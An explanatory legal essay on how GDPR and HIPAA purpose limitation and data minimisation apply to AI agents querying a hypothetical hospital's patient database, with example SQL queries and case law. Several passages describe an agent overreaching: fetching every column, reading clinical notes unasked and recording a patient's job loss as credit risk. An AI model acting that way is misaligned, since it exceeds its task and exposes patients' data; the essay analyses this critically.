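# Purpose limitation and data minimisation law for AI agents that query live databases

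## What happens when an agent queries personal data

Purpose limitation and data minimisation are two rules in Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which became enforceable in May 2018. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not then use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under data minimisation, the personal data it handles must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. In US federal law, the minimum necessary standard under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is similar to data minimisation but applies to health records.

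For most of the time these rules have existed, customer and patient databases were read by employees or by programs that ran the same query every time. In an AI agent, by contrast, a language model pursues a task by choosing and carrying out steps, and one of those steps can be a database query that nobody wrote in advance. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of research on privacy in agents, reports that such systems already run against company data warehouses. It mentions clinical agents that read patient records and analytics agents that read payroll tables.

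### A hospital's billing agent

A hypothetical hospital has a patient database with 500,000 rows, one for each patient, and 80 columns, which makes 40 million values. Some columns hold what a billing office works with: name, insurer, policy number, latest invoice, and reason for rejection. Others hold diagnoses, medication, doctors' notes, next of kin, and religion for the chaplain's use. The hospital's billing agent can read the whole database. The agent's software runs on the hospital's own computers, but its language model runs on the servers of an outside company, the model provider.

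A clerk in a hospital's billing office asks the agent why the insurer rejected Ana Moreno's March invoice. The insurer rejected it because her policy had expired and the invoice carried the old policy number. Five values in one row are enough to establish this. The same facts fall under different laws depending on whether the hospital is in an EU country or the United States.

### From the question to the answer

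The agent's software combines the clerk's question with standing instructions, a description of the tools the model can call and, often, a list of the database's tables and columns. It sends all of this to the model, where it becomes part of the context window, the text the model works from at a given moment. The provider's servers have therefore received Moreno's name and the fact that she has an unpaid hospital bill before any query has run. Lahjouji and Colaco add that the column names are sensitive too, because they reveal what an organisation records about people.

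Next the model plans. It usually works in a loop, reasoning about the goal, choosing an action, taking in the result and repeating until the task is done. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) treats this use of a model to break a task into parts as the distinctive feature of agents. For the clerk's question, the plan might be to find the patient, find the invoice, read the rejection code and look up its meaning.

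The model has no direct line to the database. It produces a tool call, a structured request that the hospital's software carries out. The request might contain this query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

`SELECT invoice_status, rejection_code, insurer, policy_number, policy_expiry FROM patients WHERE invoice_no = 20718`

It might also contain this one:

`SELECT * FROM patients WHERE surname = 'Moreno'`

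The asterisk in the shorter query means every column. If the hospital has 300 patients called Moreno, that query returns 24,000 values, including the diagnoses of 299 people the clerk never asked about, while the longer query returns five. The clerk sees the same answer on the screen either way.

The database returns the matching rows to the hospital's software, which adds them to the context window and sends the enlarged text back to the model. A conventional billing program would have read the rows on the hospital's own machines and left them there. An outside model can only work from text it receives, so the rows must be sent to it. A language model has no memory of its own, as the AEPD notes, so the software typically resends the accumulated text, including the rows, at every further step.

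Mistakes can lead an agent to retrieve more personal data than it needs. If the clerk misspells the name and the query finds nothing, the model may try a looser search that brings up other people's records. The AEPD also describes the opposite failure, in which a poorly written query returns incomplete data, the agent treats the data as complete, and its wrong inferences lead to wrong actions.

Finally, the model writes a sentence or two about the expired policy, and the clerk reads it. With a chatbot that only answered questions, an organisation could protect privacy by filtering the answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents remove that single checkpoint. They identify six channels through which data can leak: the queries an agent builds, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents, what it writes to memory, and the final answer, which is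 normally the only one the clerk sees.

Copies of personal data can remain after a conversation ends. An agent may have a long-term memory that carries information between sessions, and may use it to store past cases as examples of how to do a task. If the billing agent keeps Moreno's case as an example of how to handle expired policies, the hospital is holding Moreno's data to serve other patients. Logs hold further copies. The database may record the query, the agent's software may record each step, and the model provider may record the prompts. The AEPD is particularly concerned about the provider's logs, because an organisation that uses one model for many kinds of work sends personal data from all of them to the same provider. These logs also hold data about the clerk, such as what they asked, about whom and when.

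### Whose login, and who writes the query

How much data a single request can reach depends partly on the login the agent uses. The billing agent uses a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person. The account's standing access, meaning everything it is permitted to read whether or not it does, covers the whole database. Service accounts are convenient because one set of permissions covers every user, but the database records the same account whichever clerk made the request. To trace a query to a clerk, the hospital needs a separate record matching the clerks' requests to the account's activity.

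The alternative is delegated access, under which the agent can read only what the person making the request may read. If billing clerks cannot open doctors' notes, neither can an agent working for them. Some agents are limited in much the same way because they operate the user's cursor and read the user's screen. But delegated access gives the agent the permissions for the clerk's whole job, not just for the task at hand. If a clerk may look up any patient's invoice, the agent can read all 500,000 rows. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so a misdirected agent can reach far more data than its current request needs.

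The hospital also chooses whether the model or a programmer writes the query. With free-form SQL, the model composes whatever query seems to suit the request, within the account's permissions. This can handle questions that nobody foresaw, but the model selects the columns afresh each time, and the AEPD warns that without tight control small variations can send an agent down a different path on each run. With a fixed tool, a programmer writes the query beforehand and the model fills in a blank, such as the invoice number. This lets a person settle the selection of columns in advance and a privacy officer read it. A fixed tool isn't necessarily narrow, however, since one that returns a patient's full record still returns 80 columns.

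A simple interface turns one request into one query, which the user could in principle inspect, but a more autonomous agent decides which sources to join and, as Lahjouji and Colaco put it, "retrieves more than it returns", without anyone inspecting the separate steps.

### A live connection compared with training

A live query does not train the model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running large amounts of text through it. Personal data in that text can leave traces in the parameters, and the older research on privacy in language models is about whether a model has memorised such data and will repeat it. A live query copies the row into the context window for the model to use, leaving the parameters unchanged and the original in the database.

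If the hospital corrects Moreno's policy number at noon, a query at one o'clock returns the corrected number. If it deletes her row, later queries find nothing, although copies in memory and logs remain until someone removes them. The hospital can also cut the connection immediately, whereas removing a person's data from a trained model is much harder. However, a live connection exposes current and complete records at every request.

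The AEPD explains that agents learn from experience through stored memory, without any retraining of the model. Vendors and researchers sometimes blur this distinction by writing simply that agents "learn". A provider could still train a later model on the prompts it has logged, including the patient rows in them. That would be a separate operation with its own purpose, and the AEPD lists retraining models among the uses unrelated to the original purpose that an organisation must watch for.

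### The request in legal terms

The GDPR applies to nearly every sector, public and private. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, write that it starts from a presumption that handling personal data is illegal unless there is a sound basis for it. They trace the difference from United States law to the 1970s, when both sides had the same list of fair information practices, but European countries applied it to all information processing while the United States legislated sector by sector. They also warn that parts of the GDPR are vague and written as general principles, which is one reason why applying it to a new technology takes argument.

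In Article 4, the European Parliament and Council defined personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. Moreno's row qualifies, and so does a row that replaces her name with a patient number the hospital can look up. Billing data that reveal something about her health are also data concerning health, a category that expressly includes the provision of health care services. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026), the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing wording, and negotiations were waiting for the European Parliament to settle its position. The 2016 text remains in force until the institutions agree.

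Processing is any operation performed on personal data. The examples in Article 4 include retrieval, consultation, storage and "disclosure by transmission", so reading data counts as processing it. When the shorter query returns the records of 300 patients, the hospital has processed the data of all 300, even if the agent mentions only one patient in its answer and ignores the rest.

The controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. Here that is the hospital, which decided to have a billing agent and what the agent could read. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf. The AEPD considers an outside model service a processor if it receives personal data in the course of a controller's task, though its role is more complicated if the provider also uses the data for its own ends. The agent can be neither controller nor processor, since both definitions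 require a person, a public authority or some other body. The clerk acts under the hospital's authority. If the agent then sent a corrected claim to the insurer, the data would pass to a second controller, which is how the AEPD classifies an almost identical case.

Article 5 then sets out the principles that bind the controller. Besides purpose limitation and data minimisation, they are:

- lawfulness, fairness and transparency towards the person concerned;
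- accuracy, which includes keeping data up to date where necessary;
- storage limitation, so that data do not identify people for longer than the purpose requires;
- integrity and confidentiality, which is to say security;
- accountability, the duty to comply with all of these and to be able to demonstrate it.

The AEPD suggests first examining how the law would apply if an office assistant performed the same operations with the same data. This helps avoid treating agents as a legal novelty. A clerk who printed 300 patient records to check one invoice would have a minimisation problem under any technology. The comparison fails where the system does something an assistant would not, such as repeatedly sending data to an outside company or logging every prompt. The UK's regulator, the ICO, emphasised such differences in its January 2026 report on agentic AI, finding that a system's design and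 architecture affect how data protection law applies to it. The two positions are compatible because the legal tests are the same for the assistant and the agent, but the facts to which they apply depend on how the hospital built the system.

If the hospital is American, HIPAA applies instead. It covers health plans, clearinghouses that convert health data between formats, and providers that send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. The official summary by HHS, the US health department, calls these covered entities. They may use and disclose protected health information only as the rules permit or the patient authorises in writing. This information includes facts about payment for care, so Moreno's rejected invoice is protected even with every diagnosis removed. A hospital doesn't need the patient's permission to use the information for treatment,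 payment or health care operations, and the clerk's work counts as payment because it is part of the hospital's effort to get paid. For payment, the minimum necessary standard requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only what that purpose requires. An outside company that handles the information on a hospital's behalf, such as for billing or data analysis, is a business associate and needs a contract with set safeguards. A model provider that works on billing queries appears to meet that description. Parts of the rules also bind business associates directly, according to the applicability section in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. HIPAA also distinguishes use inside an organisation from disclosure, which includes giving anyone outside the organisation access, according to the definitions in Interhack's *Part 160*, an unofficial copy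 of the rule.

The clerk's request then breaks down as follows.

| Step | Operation under the GDPR | Status under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|
| The question, with the patient's name, goes to the model provider | Disclosure by transmission | Disclosure |
| The database finds and returns rows | Retrieval, consultation | Use |
| The rows go to the provider in the context window | Disclosure by transmission | Disclosure |
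| The clerk reads the answer | Consultation, use | Use |
| The hospital keeps memory and logs | Storage | Information held by a covered entity |
| The provider keeps prompts in its logs | Storage | Information held by a business associate |

A hospital that ran the model on its own machines would make none of the disclosures in this table under either law, but it would still have to justify the query.

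### Five questions about a query

Anyone who checks the clerk's request against these laws has five matters to settle: purpose, need, ground, responsibility and proof.

The purpose of a query could be described as explaining one rejected invoice, as billing, or as running a hospital, and the broader the description, the more data it will seem to justify. The ICO lists purposes set too broadly, to allow for open-ended tasks, among the new risks that agents bring. Testing necessity means comparing the data the query fetched, whether five values or 24,000, with the data that purpose required. The ICO's examples of poor implementation include agents connected to databases that their tasks do not require, which suggests that the comparison begins with the agent's access, before it runs any query.

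The ground is the legal permission for the processing. In the EU, it must be one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR, and health data must meet a further condition. In the United States, the main ground is HIPAA's permission to use health information for payment. The hospital, as the deploying organisation, is primarily responsible, even for what the model did unprompted. Its contract with the provider determines part of the remaining responsibility.

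The GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complied. This is hard to do after the fact, because an agent may have written its query seconds before running it, for a reason recorded only in its context window. Article 5 does not specify whether the controller must account for each query separately or may account for the agent as a whole.

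## Purpose limitation: what a query is for

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR sets out the purpose limitation rule and requires the purposes of collection to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". The EU's highest court, the CJEU, read the rule as two requirements in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). The purposes of collection must meet that standard, and everything done with the data afterwards must be compatible with them.

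An organisation must identify its purposes and state them clearly by the time it collects data. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national data protection authorities cooperated before the GDPR, explained why in its press release *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013). People who hand over their data usually have expectations about how the recipient will use it, and honouring those expectations preserves trust and legal certainty.

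The requirement about later use applies to every query an agent runs, because the CJEU held that any processing after the initial collection counts as "further" processing, whatever its purpose. But compatibility comes into question only if the purpose of the later processing differs from the purpose of collection. Deciding whether it differs requires comparing two descriptions of purpose, and the result depends on how precisely the organisation has worded them.

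### How specific a purpose must be

The GDPR does not define "specified". The Working Party explained the term in detail in its Opinion 03/2013, adopted in April 2013. *Article 29 Working Party clarifies purpose limitation principle* (Hunton Privacy Blog, 2013) explains that the opinion interprets the same principle in the GDPR's predecessor, the Data Protection Directive, and pays special attention to big data. The opinion was advisory and was not written with agents in mind, but the wording it interprets is close to the GDPR's.

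The trade magazine CMO reported at the time, in *EU watchdog*, that the Working Party considered "improved user experience", "marketing", "IT security" and "future research" too vague to stand alone. The remedy, according to a law firm's summary in WSGR Data Advisor's *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle* (2013), is to break a general purpose into sub-purposes. A hospital could divide "billing" into sending invoices, investigating rejected claims and pursuing unpaid bills. The division matters because each task needs different data. Pursuing an unpaid bill requires a postal address, which doesn't help explain why an insurer rejected a claim.

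In *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance updated in March 2026, the UK regulator (the ICO) advises that an organisation will probably comply with the requirement to specify its purposes if it lists them in its records of processing and in the privacy information it gives people. It doesn't need a special document. The ICO adds that no wording can make fundamentally unfair processing lawful. It also tells organisations to review their processing regularly for "function creep", the gradual spread of data into uses that nobody specified at the start. A new use normally requires someone to change the program in a conventional billing system, but with an agent it can begin when an employee asks a new kind of question. A review of the documents alone will miss this, so the reviewer also has to look at what employees ask and what the agent fetches.

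### When a different use is compatible

The GDPR does not forbid all changes of purpose. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), two legal scholars writing about machine learning, describe it as permitting them under narrow conditions. Article 5 treats research, archiving in the public interest and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards, and an organisation can also rely on the person's consent or on certain EU or national laws. Otherwise, under Article 6(4), it must take at least five factors into account:

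- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special category data such as health data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- the existence of safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes.

The Digi case shows how the test works. After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a leading Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It did not delete the copy after fixing the fault. In September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed data on around 322,000 people and alerted the company. The Hungarian data protection authority fined Digi 100 million forint, about €248,000, for keeping a large amount of identifiable data for nearly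 18 months without any purpose.

Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original data, because it guaranteed access to subscribers' data until engineers had corrected the errors. The authority replied that testing and correcting errors was a distinct purpose. The CJEU adopted this narrower description, but indicated that the purpose was compatible with the original one of concluding and performing subscription contracts. Errors in the database could disrupt the service customers had signed up for, and correcting them was consistent with customers' legitimate expectations. The Court asked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Its answer on retention went against Digi, because a company may keep a test copy only for as long as the tests and corrections require, and forgetting to delete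 it is no defence.

The ruling makes it difficult for an organisation to describe every use of data by its ultimate business aim. If the billing agent stores Ana Moreno's case as an example for handling later patients, the copy's purpose is to improve the agent. A better agent may help the hospital get paid, but the hospital still has to compare the copy's purpose with the purpose of collection and set a deletion date for the copy. A hospital that copies patient records to test a new agent is even closer to Digi's position. However, nothing in the file before the CJEU suggested that Digi's data were sensitive, so a hospital could not assume the same result for health data.

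It is less clear how many of the five factors an organisation has to satisfy. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* treats them as examples and suggests that meeting even one may be enough. That seems too generous, since the CJEU told national courts to take all five into account along with the other circumstances of the case. If one factor were enough, a strong safeguard such as encryption would permit any reuse.

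### Three places to look for an agent's purpose

The purpose of an agent's query could be the purpose for which the hospital collected the data, the purpose for which it deployed the agent, or the request the user typed. These are usually the same when a programmer writes a fixed query for a known task, but with an agent they can differ. Article 5 does not settle which one governs.

The law's text favours the **purpose of collection**, because Article 5 measures all later use against it. The hospital also explained this purpose to its patients, and nobody can change it by configuring software or typing a question. But the hospital collects patient data for many purposes, recording insurers for billing, diagnoses for treatment and religion for the chaplain. If a query only had to serve one of these purposes, a billing agent could read patients' religion. The hospital could instead attach a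 purpose to each column, although some columns have several, since a diagnosis both guides treatment and supports an insurance claim. Even then, a column's purpose does not show why a particular query read it.

The **purpose of the deployment** has the advantage that someone accountable chooses it. The hospital, as controller, sets this purpose when it decides what the agent is for, and a privacy officer can examine that decision before the first query runs. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter on agents by the UK regulator, the ICO, recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, so that an organisation understands the scope of each activity and has evidence of compliance. *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, by the privacy lawyer Webber, goes further and advises organisations to define in advance which data the agent can read, which outside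 services it can call and when a person must step in.

The weakness of this approach is that the hospital writes the description itself. A narrow description will block some useful questions, so the hospital has a reason to set the purpose too broadly, a risk the ICO has pointed out. Even a well-drafted deployment purpose covers thousands of different queries, and nobody can tell from it which ones fetched more than the clerk needed.

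**The user's request** is the most precise of the three. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, October 2026) argues that data minimisation rules have been weakened partly because companies define their purposes broadly, for example as "improving services". Since an agent receives its task from a user, the paper suggests tying minimisation to "user-authorized tasks rather than company-specified purposes". This gives a usable standard for the clerk's question about Moreno's invoice, because explaining one rejection takes five values from one row.

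The proposal fits consumers better than employees. Kochar and colleagues have in mind someone who asks an agent to book a trip using their own name, dates and calendar. That person can decide what the agent may do with their data, but a hospital clerk cannot decide that for Moreno. If a clerk asks about a neighbour's illness out of curiosity, the hospital has no legitimate purpose for the query, even though the clerk has authorised the task and the agent needs the diagnosis to complete it.

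It can also be hard to determine what data a task expressed in ordinary language requires, which Kochar and colleagues call the semantic boundary problem. "Sort out the Moreno invoice" could mean finding the reason for the rejection, sending a corrected claim to the insurer or asking Moreno to pay. Each reading justifies a different query, and the model chooses a reading itself unless it asks the clerk.

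It makes most sense to treat the purpose of collection, the agent's purposes and the user's request as successive limits. The purpose of collection sets the outer boundary. Within it, the hospital specifies which purposes this agent serves, in terms that someone can check. The request then determines what the agent needs on one occasion. A user's authorisation can narrow the hospital's purpose but cannot create a new one. The GDPR does not expressly set out this order, but the order preserves both what the law requires of the controller and the precision that Kochar and colleagues want.

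### Whether "answering staff questions" is a purpose

Suppose the hospital's records describe the agent's purpose as "answering staff questions". That description is accurate and matches what employees see, but a patient cannot learn from it why the hospital is reading their record.

The AEPD states that "the use of an AI agent is not a purpose in itself". It treats agents as a means of processing data, which a controller chooses as it would any other system. "Answering staff questions" therefore describes a means rather than a purpose. The AEPD compares an agent to an office assistant. An assistant who opened a patient's file and gave "a colleague asked me something" as the reason would not have explained why the hospital needed the information.

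The phrase is also too broad, which is a concern the ICO raises. It covers the clerk's question about an invoice, a fundraiser's question about wealthy patients and an employee's question about a neighbour's illness, so nobody can use it to decide whether a query is compatible with the reason for collecting the data, or how much data the query should fetch. It is at least as vague as "improved user experience", which the Working Party rejected in 2013.

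A better entry would be "finding out why insurers reject claims and correcting those claims". From this, a patient can understand what the hospital does with the data, and a privacy officer would have grounds to object if the agent starts to read the chaplain's column. If the hospital wants the agent to help with appointments too, it can list that as a separate purpose with separate permissions.

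If a hospital lists specific purposes for an agent, a clerk with a reasonable question that nobody foresaw may have to wait until the hospital extends the list. This is a drawback because much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle such questions. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether an entirely open-ended agent can have a specified purpose. A billing agent is a much easier case because a billing office can describe most of its work in advance.

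### The invoice question and the search for donors

The clerk's question about Moreno's invoice easily satisfies purpose limitation. The hospital collected her insurance details to get paid, it deployed the agent to investigate rejected claims, and the clerk asked about a rejected claim. Because the query serves the same purpose as the collection, the compatibility test does not apply under the CJEU's reasoning in Digi. The query may still fetch more data than it needs, but that is a question of data minimisation.

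Now suppose a fundraiser at the hospital asks the same agent for a list of former patients who are likely to donate. The agent searches for people with private insurance who paid large invoices promptly, and removes those who have died. It reads many of the same columns as it does for billing. The hospital did not mention fundraising when it collected the data, no patient has consented to this use, and no specific law provides for it, so the hospital must apply the five factors. The table below compares its position with Digi's.

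| Factor | Digi's test database | The hospital's donor search |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Errors could disrupt the service customers had signed up for | Both bring in money, but neither a patient's care nor their bill depends on donations |
| Context and relationship | Customers could expect the company to correct errors | Patients gave their details to receive care and have it paid for |
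| Nature of the data | No sign of sensitive data | Payment records that reveal hospital treatment |
| Consequences for people | No harm apparent from the copying itself | Unwanted appeals, and possible pressure on patients who still need the hospital |
| Safeguards | No sign that they were lacking; the national court had to check | Clinical columns can stay hidden, but the final list must identify people |

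The hospital's best argument is that the data stay inside the organisation and that a polite letter does little damage. It could strengthen this argument by leaving out current patients and honouring every objection. These measures would reduce the consequences for patients, but the two purposes would still be unlinked and patients would still not expect the use. In a similar example, the ICO considers it incompatible for a family doctor to give a patient list to a spouse's travel agency so that it can offer holidays to patients who need to recuperate. The doctor's case is worse because another business receives the list, but both cases involve using records of medical care to decide whom to ask for money.

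The donor search is therefore very likely incompatible. The hospital would need the patients' consent to use their existing records this way. For future patients, it could name fundraising as a purpose from the start, although it would still need a lawful basis and a legitimate purpose.

A fundraiser with a spreadsheet would break the same rule, but an agent makes the breach easier to commit. Without one, the fundraiser might have had to ask a database administrator for an extract, and the administrator might have asked what it was for. With the agent, the fundraiser only has to type a sentence. The example also shows the danger of letting the user's request define the purpose, because the fundraiser's request is clear and the agent can select exactly the data it requires, yet the query still breaks the rule.

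### When the agent reads clinical notes unasked

The purpose of processing can also change during a task without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an insurer rejects a claim for a patient's scan as medically unnecessary, and a clerk asks the agent why. The agent can answer from the rejection code, but it goes on to plan an appeal and searches the doctor's notes for evidence that the patient needed the scan.

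The hospital can argue that this use is compatible. Doctors wrote the notes for treatment, but showing that a treatment was necessary is closely linked to getting an insurer to pay for it, and a patient who relies on insurance might expect the hospital to defend the claim. But the clerk asked only for an explanation, and the agent did not need the notes to give one. If the hospital wants the agent to prepare appeals, it should specify that purpose and decide beforehand which notes the agent can read.

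The position is worse if the agent reads in the notes that the patient has lost a job and writes in the billing record that the patient is unlikely to pay. The patient told a doctor about the job loss to receive care, and the hospital is now using that information to assess credit. The ICO warns that more capable agents may re-purpose information collected for something else, process more information than their developers anticipated, and draw on special category data in unexpected ways while pursuing an open-ended goal. The AEPD likewise lists the unlawful use of special category data among the possible results of an uncontrolled reasoning process.

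The hospital is responsible in both versions. An agent cannot be a controller, so the hospital cannot attribute the new purpose to the agent as though it were an independent organisation. The ICO accepts that organisations may not fully control how an agent behaves, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The hospital also gave the agent access to the notes.

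The hospital also cannot pass the responsibility to the clerk, who asked a proper question and may never learn what the agent read. The AEPD accepts that users and supervisors should have clearly assigned responsibilities, but only within limits, and says these cannot replace the controller's own diligence in choosing and designing the system. Showing that it never intended the agent to read the notes would not help the hospital. In Digi, the CJEU considered the company's mistake irrelevant to whether it had kept data too long, and the same reasoning plausibly extends to an unintended use. Intention can still affect the size of a fine under Article 83.

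Webber notes that drift can also change the lawful basis for the processing, create new duties to inform people and, where the risk is high, require an impact assessment. The duty to inform is particularly hard to meet when using agents. The AEPD explains that a controller must tell people about a new purpose before processing their data for it, but if an agent changes course mid-task, nobody at the hospital knows about the new purpose until the query has run. The hospital can comply only by anticipating the change, either by blocking the agent's access to the notes or by making it stop for approval before it reads them.

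### The UK's new rules on further use

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament has since rewritten the rules on further use of personal data. Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed Article 6(4) from the UK GDPR and inserted a new Article 8A. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought section 71 into force on 5 February 2026, together with the schedule that lists purposes treated as compatible. All of the Act's data protection provisions are now in force, according to the June 2026 update of the ICO's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025).

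The five factors survive almost unchanged. Article 8A also lists the purposes that an organisation can treat as compatible without weighing them:

- a new purpose to which the person has consented;
- research, archiving in the public interest and statistics, subject to safeguards;
- ensuring or demonstrating compliance with the data protection principles;
- certain public interest objectives, where another law authorises the processing;
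- the situations listed in Annex 2, among them emergencies, crime, taxation, the protection of vulnerable people and legal obligations.

Parliament added the compliance purpose and the Annex 2 situations, while the other entries have counterparts in the EU text.

The rules are stricter for data that an organisation collected on the basis of consent. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* explains that the organisation cannot rely on the five factors. It needs fresh consent or one of the listed purposes, and some of those purposes apply only if it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent. Reuse for research always requires fresh consent.

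Parliament also stated in a new Article 5(3) that compatibility alone does not make processing lawful. An organisation must always identify a lawful basis for the new purpose, and for health data it must meet a further condition. The EU text is more lenient because, under recital 50, a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection.

The uses that Parliament added make the main difference for the billing agent. A UK hospital that asks the agent to look for signs of insurance fraud can rely on the crime condition in Annex 2, whereas an EU hospital without a specific law to rely on would have to weigh the five factors. A UK hospital can also reuse patient data to check whether its agent has followed the data protection principles. The search for donors is on neither list, so a UK hospital would have to weigh the five factors and would very probably reach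 the same result as an EU hospital.

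## Data minimisation: what a query may fetch

The clerk's question about Ana Moreno's invoice serves a proper purpose, but the agent may still read only the hospital data about her that it needs to answer it. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Data are adequate if they suffice for the purpose, relevant if they bear on it, and limited to what is necessary if the organisation could not reasonably achieve the purpose with less. Moreno's name alone would be inadequate to answer the question, and her religion would be irrelevant to it. Her diagnosis could be relevant to an insurance claim, but it is not necessary to explain an expired policy.

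Article 25(2) applies the principle to system setup by requiring controllers to ensure that "by default, only personal data which are necessary for each specific purpose" are processed, even if nobody changes the settings. The duty covers the amount of data collected, the extent of the processing, the storage period and the data's accessibility. Accessibility matters most here because the hospital collected its patient data long before it had an agent, and by connecting the agent it decides what can reach those data.

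The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national regulators cooperate, interprets the duty in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). It advises controllers to assess what access is necessary and to control access along the whole path the data take. A controller that buys ready-made software must switch off any functions that have no legal basis or do not fit its purposes. If a vendor's agent comes connected to all 80 columns, the hospital must therefore narrow the connection before anyone uses it. The controller may consider cost when choosing between effective measures, but cost does not excuse leaving the principles unprotected.

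### Five amounts that can be excessive

An agent can handle too much data at five points. The hospital can give it too much standing access, and its query can retrieve too many rows or columns. The hospital's software can send the model more than it needs, the answer can show the clerk too much, and the agent's memory can keep too much afterwards. The table compares a narrow and a wide design for Moreno's invoice, assuming the billing office works with 12 of the 80 columns.

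| Amount | Narrow design | Wide design |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 12 columns for 500,000 patients, or 6 million values | The whole database, or 40 million values |
| Retrieved from the database | 4 values | 24,000 values, from all 300 patients called Moreno |
| Sent to the model | 4 values, again at each later step | 24,000 values, again at each later step |
| Shown to the clerk | One sentence about the expired policy | The same sentence |
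| Kept in memory | A general rule about checking expiry dates | Moreno's full row, or 80 values |

A hospital can reduce one of these amounts without reducing the others. Its software could retrieve Moreno's full row, remove 76 of the values and send the model only the other four. That would protect her from unnecessary disclosure to the model provider, but the agent's software would still have read the full row. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, describe a similar case, where a hospital sends patient data to a cloud company that runs a disease-prediction model. They point out that where an organisation removes data reflects whom it trusts. If the provider removes the data, the hospital has already trusted it with the full set.

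The agent can also use a value without showing it to anyone at the hospital. The AEPD lists this as a possible benefit of agents, since a task may require sensitive data that no employee needs to see. The billing agent could check a treatment code against a policy and tell the clerk only whether the policy covers the treatment. But if the model does the checking, the code still goes to the model's provider.

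The AEPD recommends separating an agent's memory by type of processing, case or user, and setting deletion dates for different kinds of data. It also suggests switching memory off for particular subtasks. The billing agent rarely needs to remember a patient, because a stored rule such as "compare the policy's expiry date with the date of the invoice" is as useful for the next case as Moreno's row would be.

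### What the EU Court means by necessary

The CJEU examined a single unnecessary item of data in the Mousse case, which it summarised in the press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). The French railway company SNCF Connect required online ticket buyers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, which found no infringement in 2021. Mousse challenged that decision before France's Council of State, which referred the question to the CJEU.

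The company used the titles to personalise its commercial messages. The Court found that this was not "objectively indispensable" to performing a contract for rail transport, because the company could address its customers in generic, inclusive terms, which the Court called a workable and less intrusive solution. The company also could not rely on its legitimate interests if it processed more data than was strictly necessary for them.

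These tests formally belong to the lawful bases in Article 6, but the Court also described data minimisation as an expression of the principle of proportionality, and its comparison is just as useful for a query. If the hospital has a workable way to answer the clerk with less data, it will struggle to call the additional data necessary. Requesting every column is common and means the model doesn't have to choose, but naming the columns is nearly always workable. The French court had asked about common practice in commercial communication, but that practice did not justify collecting titles.

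The other ruling concerned far more data. Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over personalised advertising on Facebook. In *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the CJEU held that data minimisation bars a company from aggregating and analysing all the personal data it has obtained, whatever its age or type, to target advertising. According to *The Data Brief*, a newsletter from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, the Court drew on its 2022 ruling about a tax authority. A controller may not collect data in a generalised and indiscriminate manner, or collect data that its purpose does not strictly require.

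A hospital that wants its bills paid has a stronger case than a social network that wants to sell advertising, so Schrems does not directly decide what a billing agent may read. It does suggest two checks on the agent's access: how far back it goes, and whether it distinguishes between types of data. An agent that can read all 80 columns, including for patients who settled their last bill ten years ago, fails both. However, the Court was ruling on data that a company had aggregated and analysed, and was not asked about data that a system could have read but never did.

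### Matching the query to the question

The narrow query for Moreno's invoice fetched five values, but the clerk had already supplied one of them, the invoice's status, by saying that the insurer rejected it. Without that column, the query returns four values from one row: the rejection code, the insurer, the policy number and the policy's expiry date. A cautious programmer might keep the status in case a colleague has since corrected the invoice. Both versions are defensible, and necessity does not have to mean the smallest possible query. The full row of 80 values is much harder to defend, because at least 75 of them do not help explain the rejection.

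Now suppose the clerk's manager asks for the most common reasons for rejection in March, when insurers rejected 1,200 invoices. The agent could fetch all 1,200 rows with every column and let the model count them. That would send 96,000 values to the provider. It could instead ask the database to do the counting:

`SELECT rejection_code, COUNT(*) FROM patients WHERE invoice_status = 'rejected' AND invoice_month = '2026-03' GROUP BY rejection_code`

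If insurers use 12 rejection codes, this returns 12 counts, one per code. The database must still read the 1,200 invoices to count them, which is processing, but the model doesn't receive any patient's row. The answer will probably be better too, since databases count more reliably than language models. The European Data Protection Board advises controllers to use aggregated data whenever possible, so the manager's question justifies fetching only the counts.

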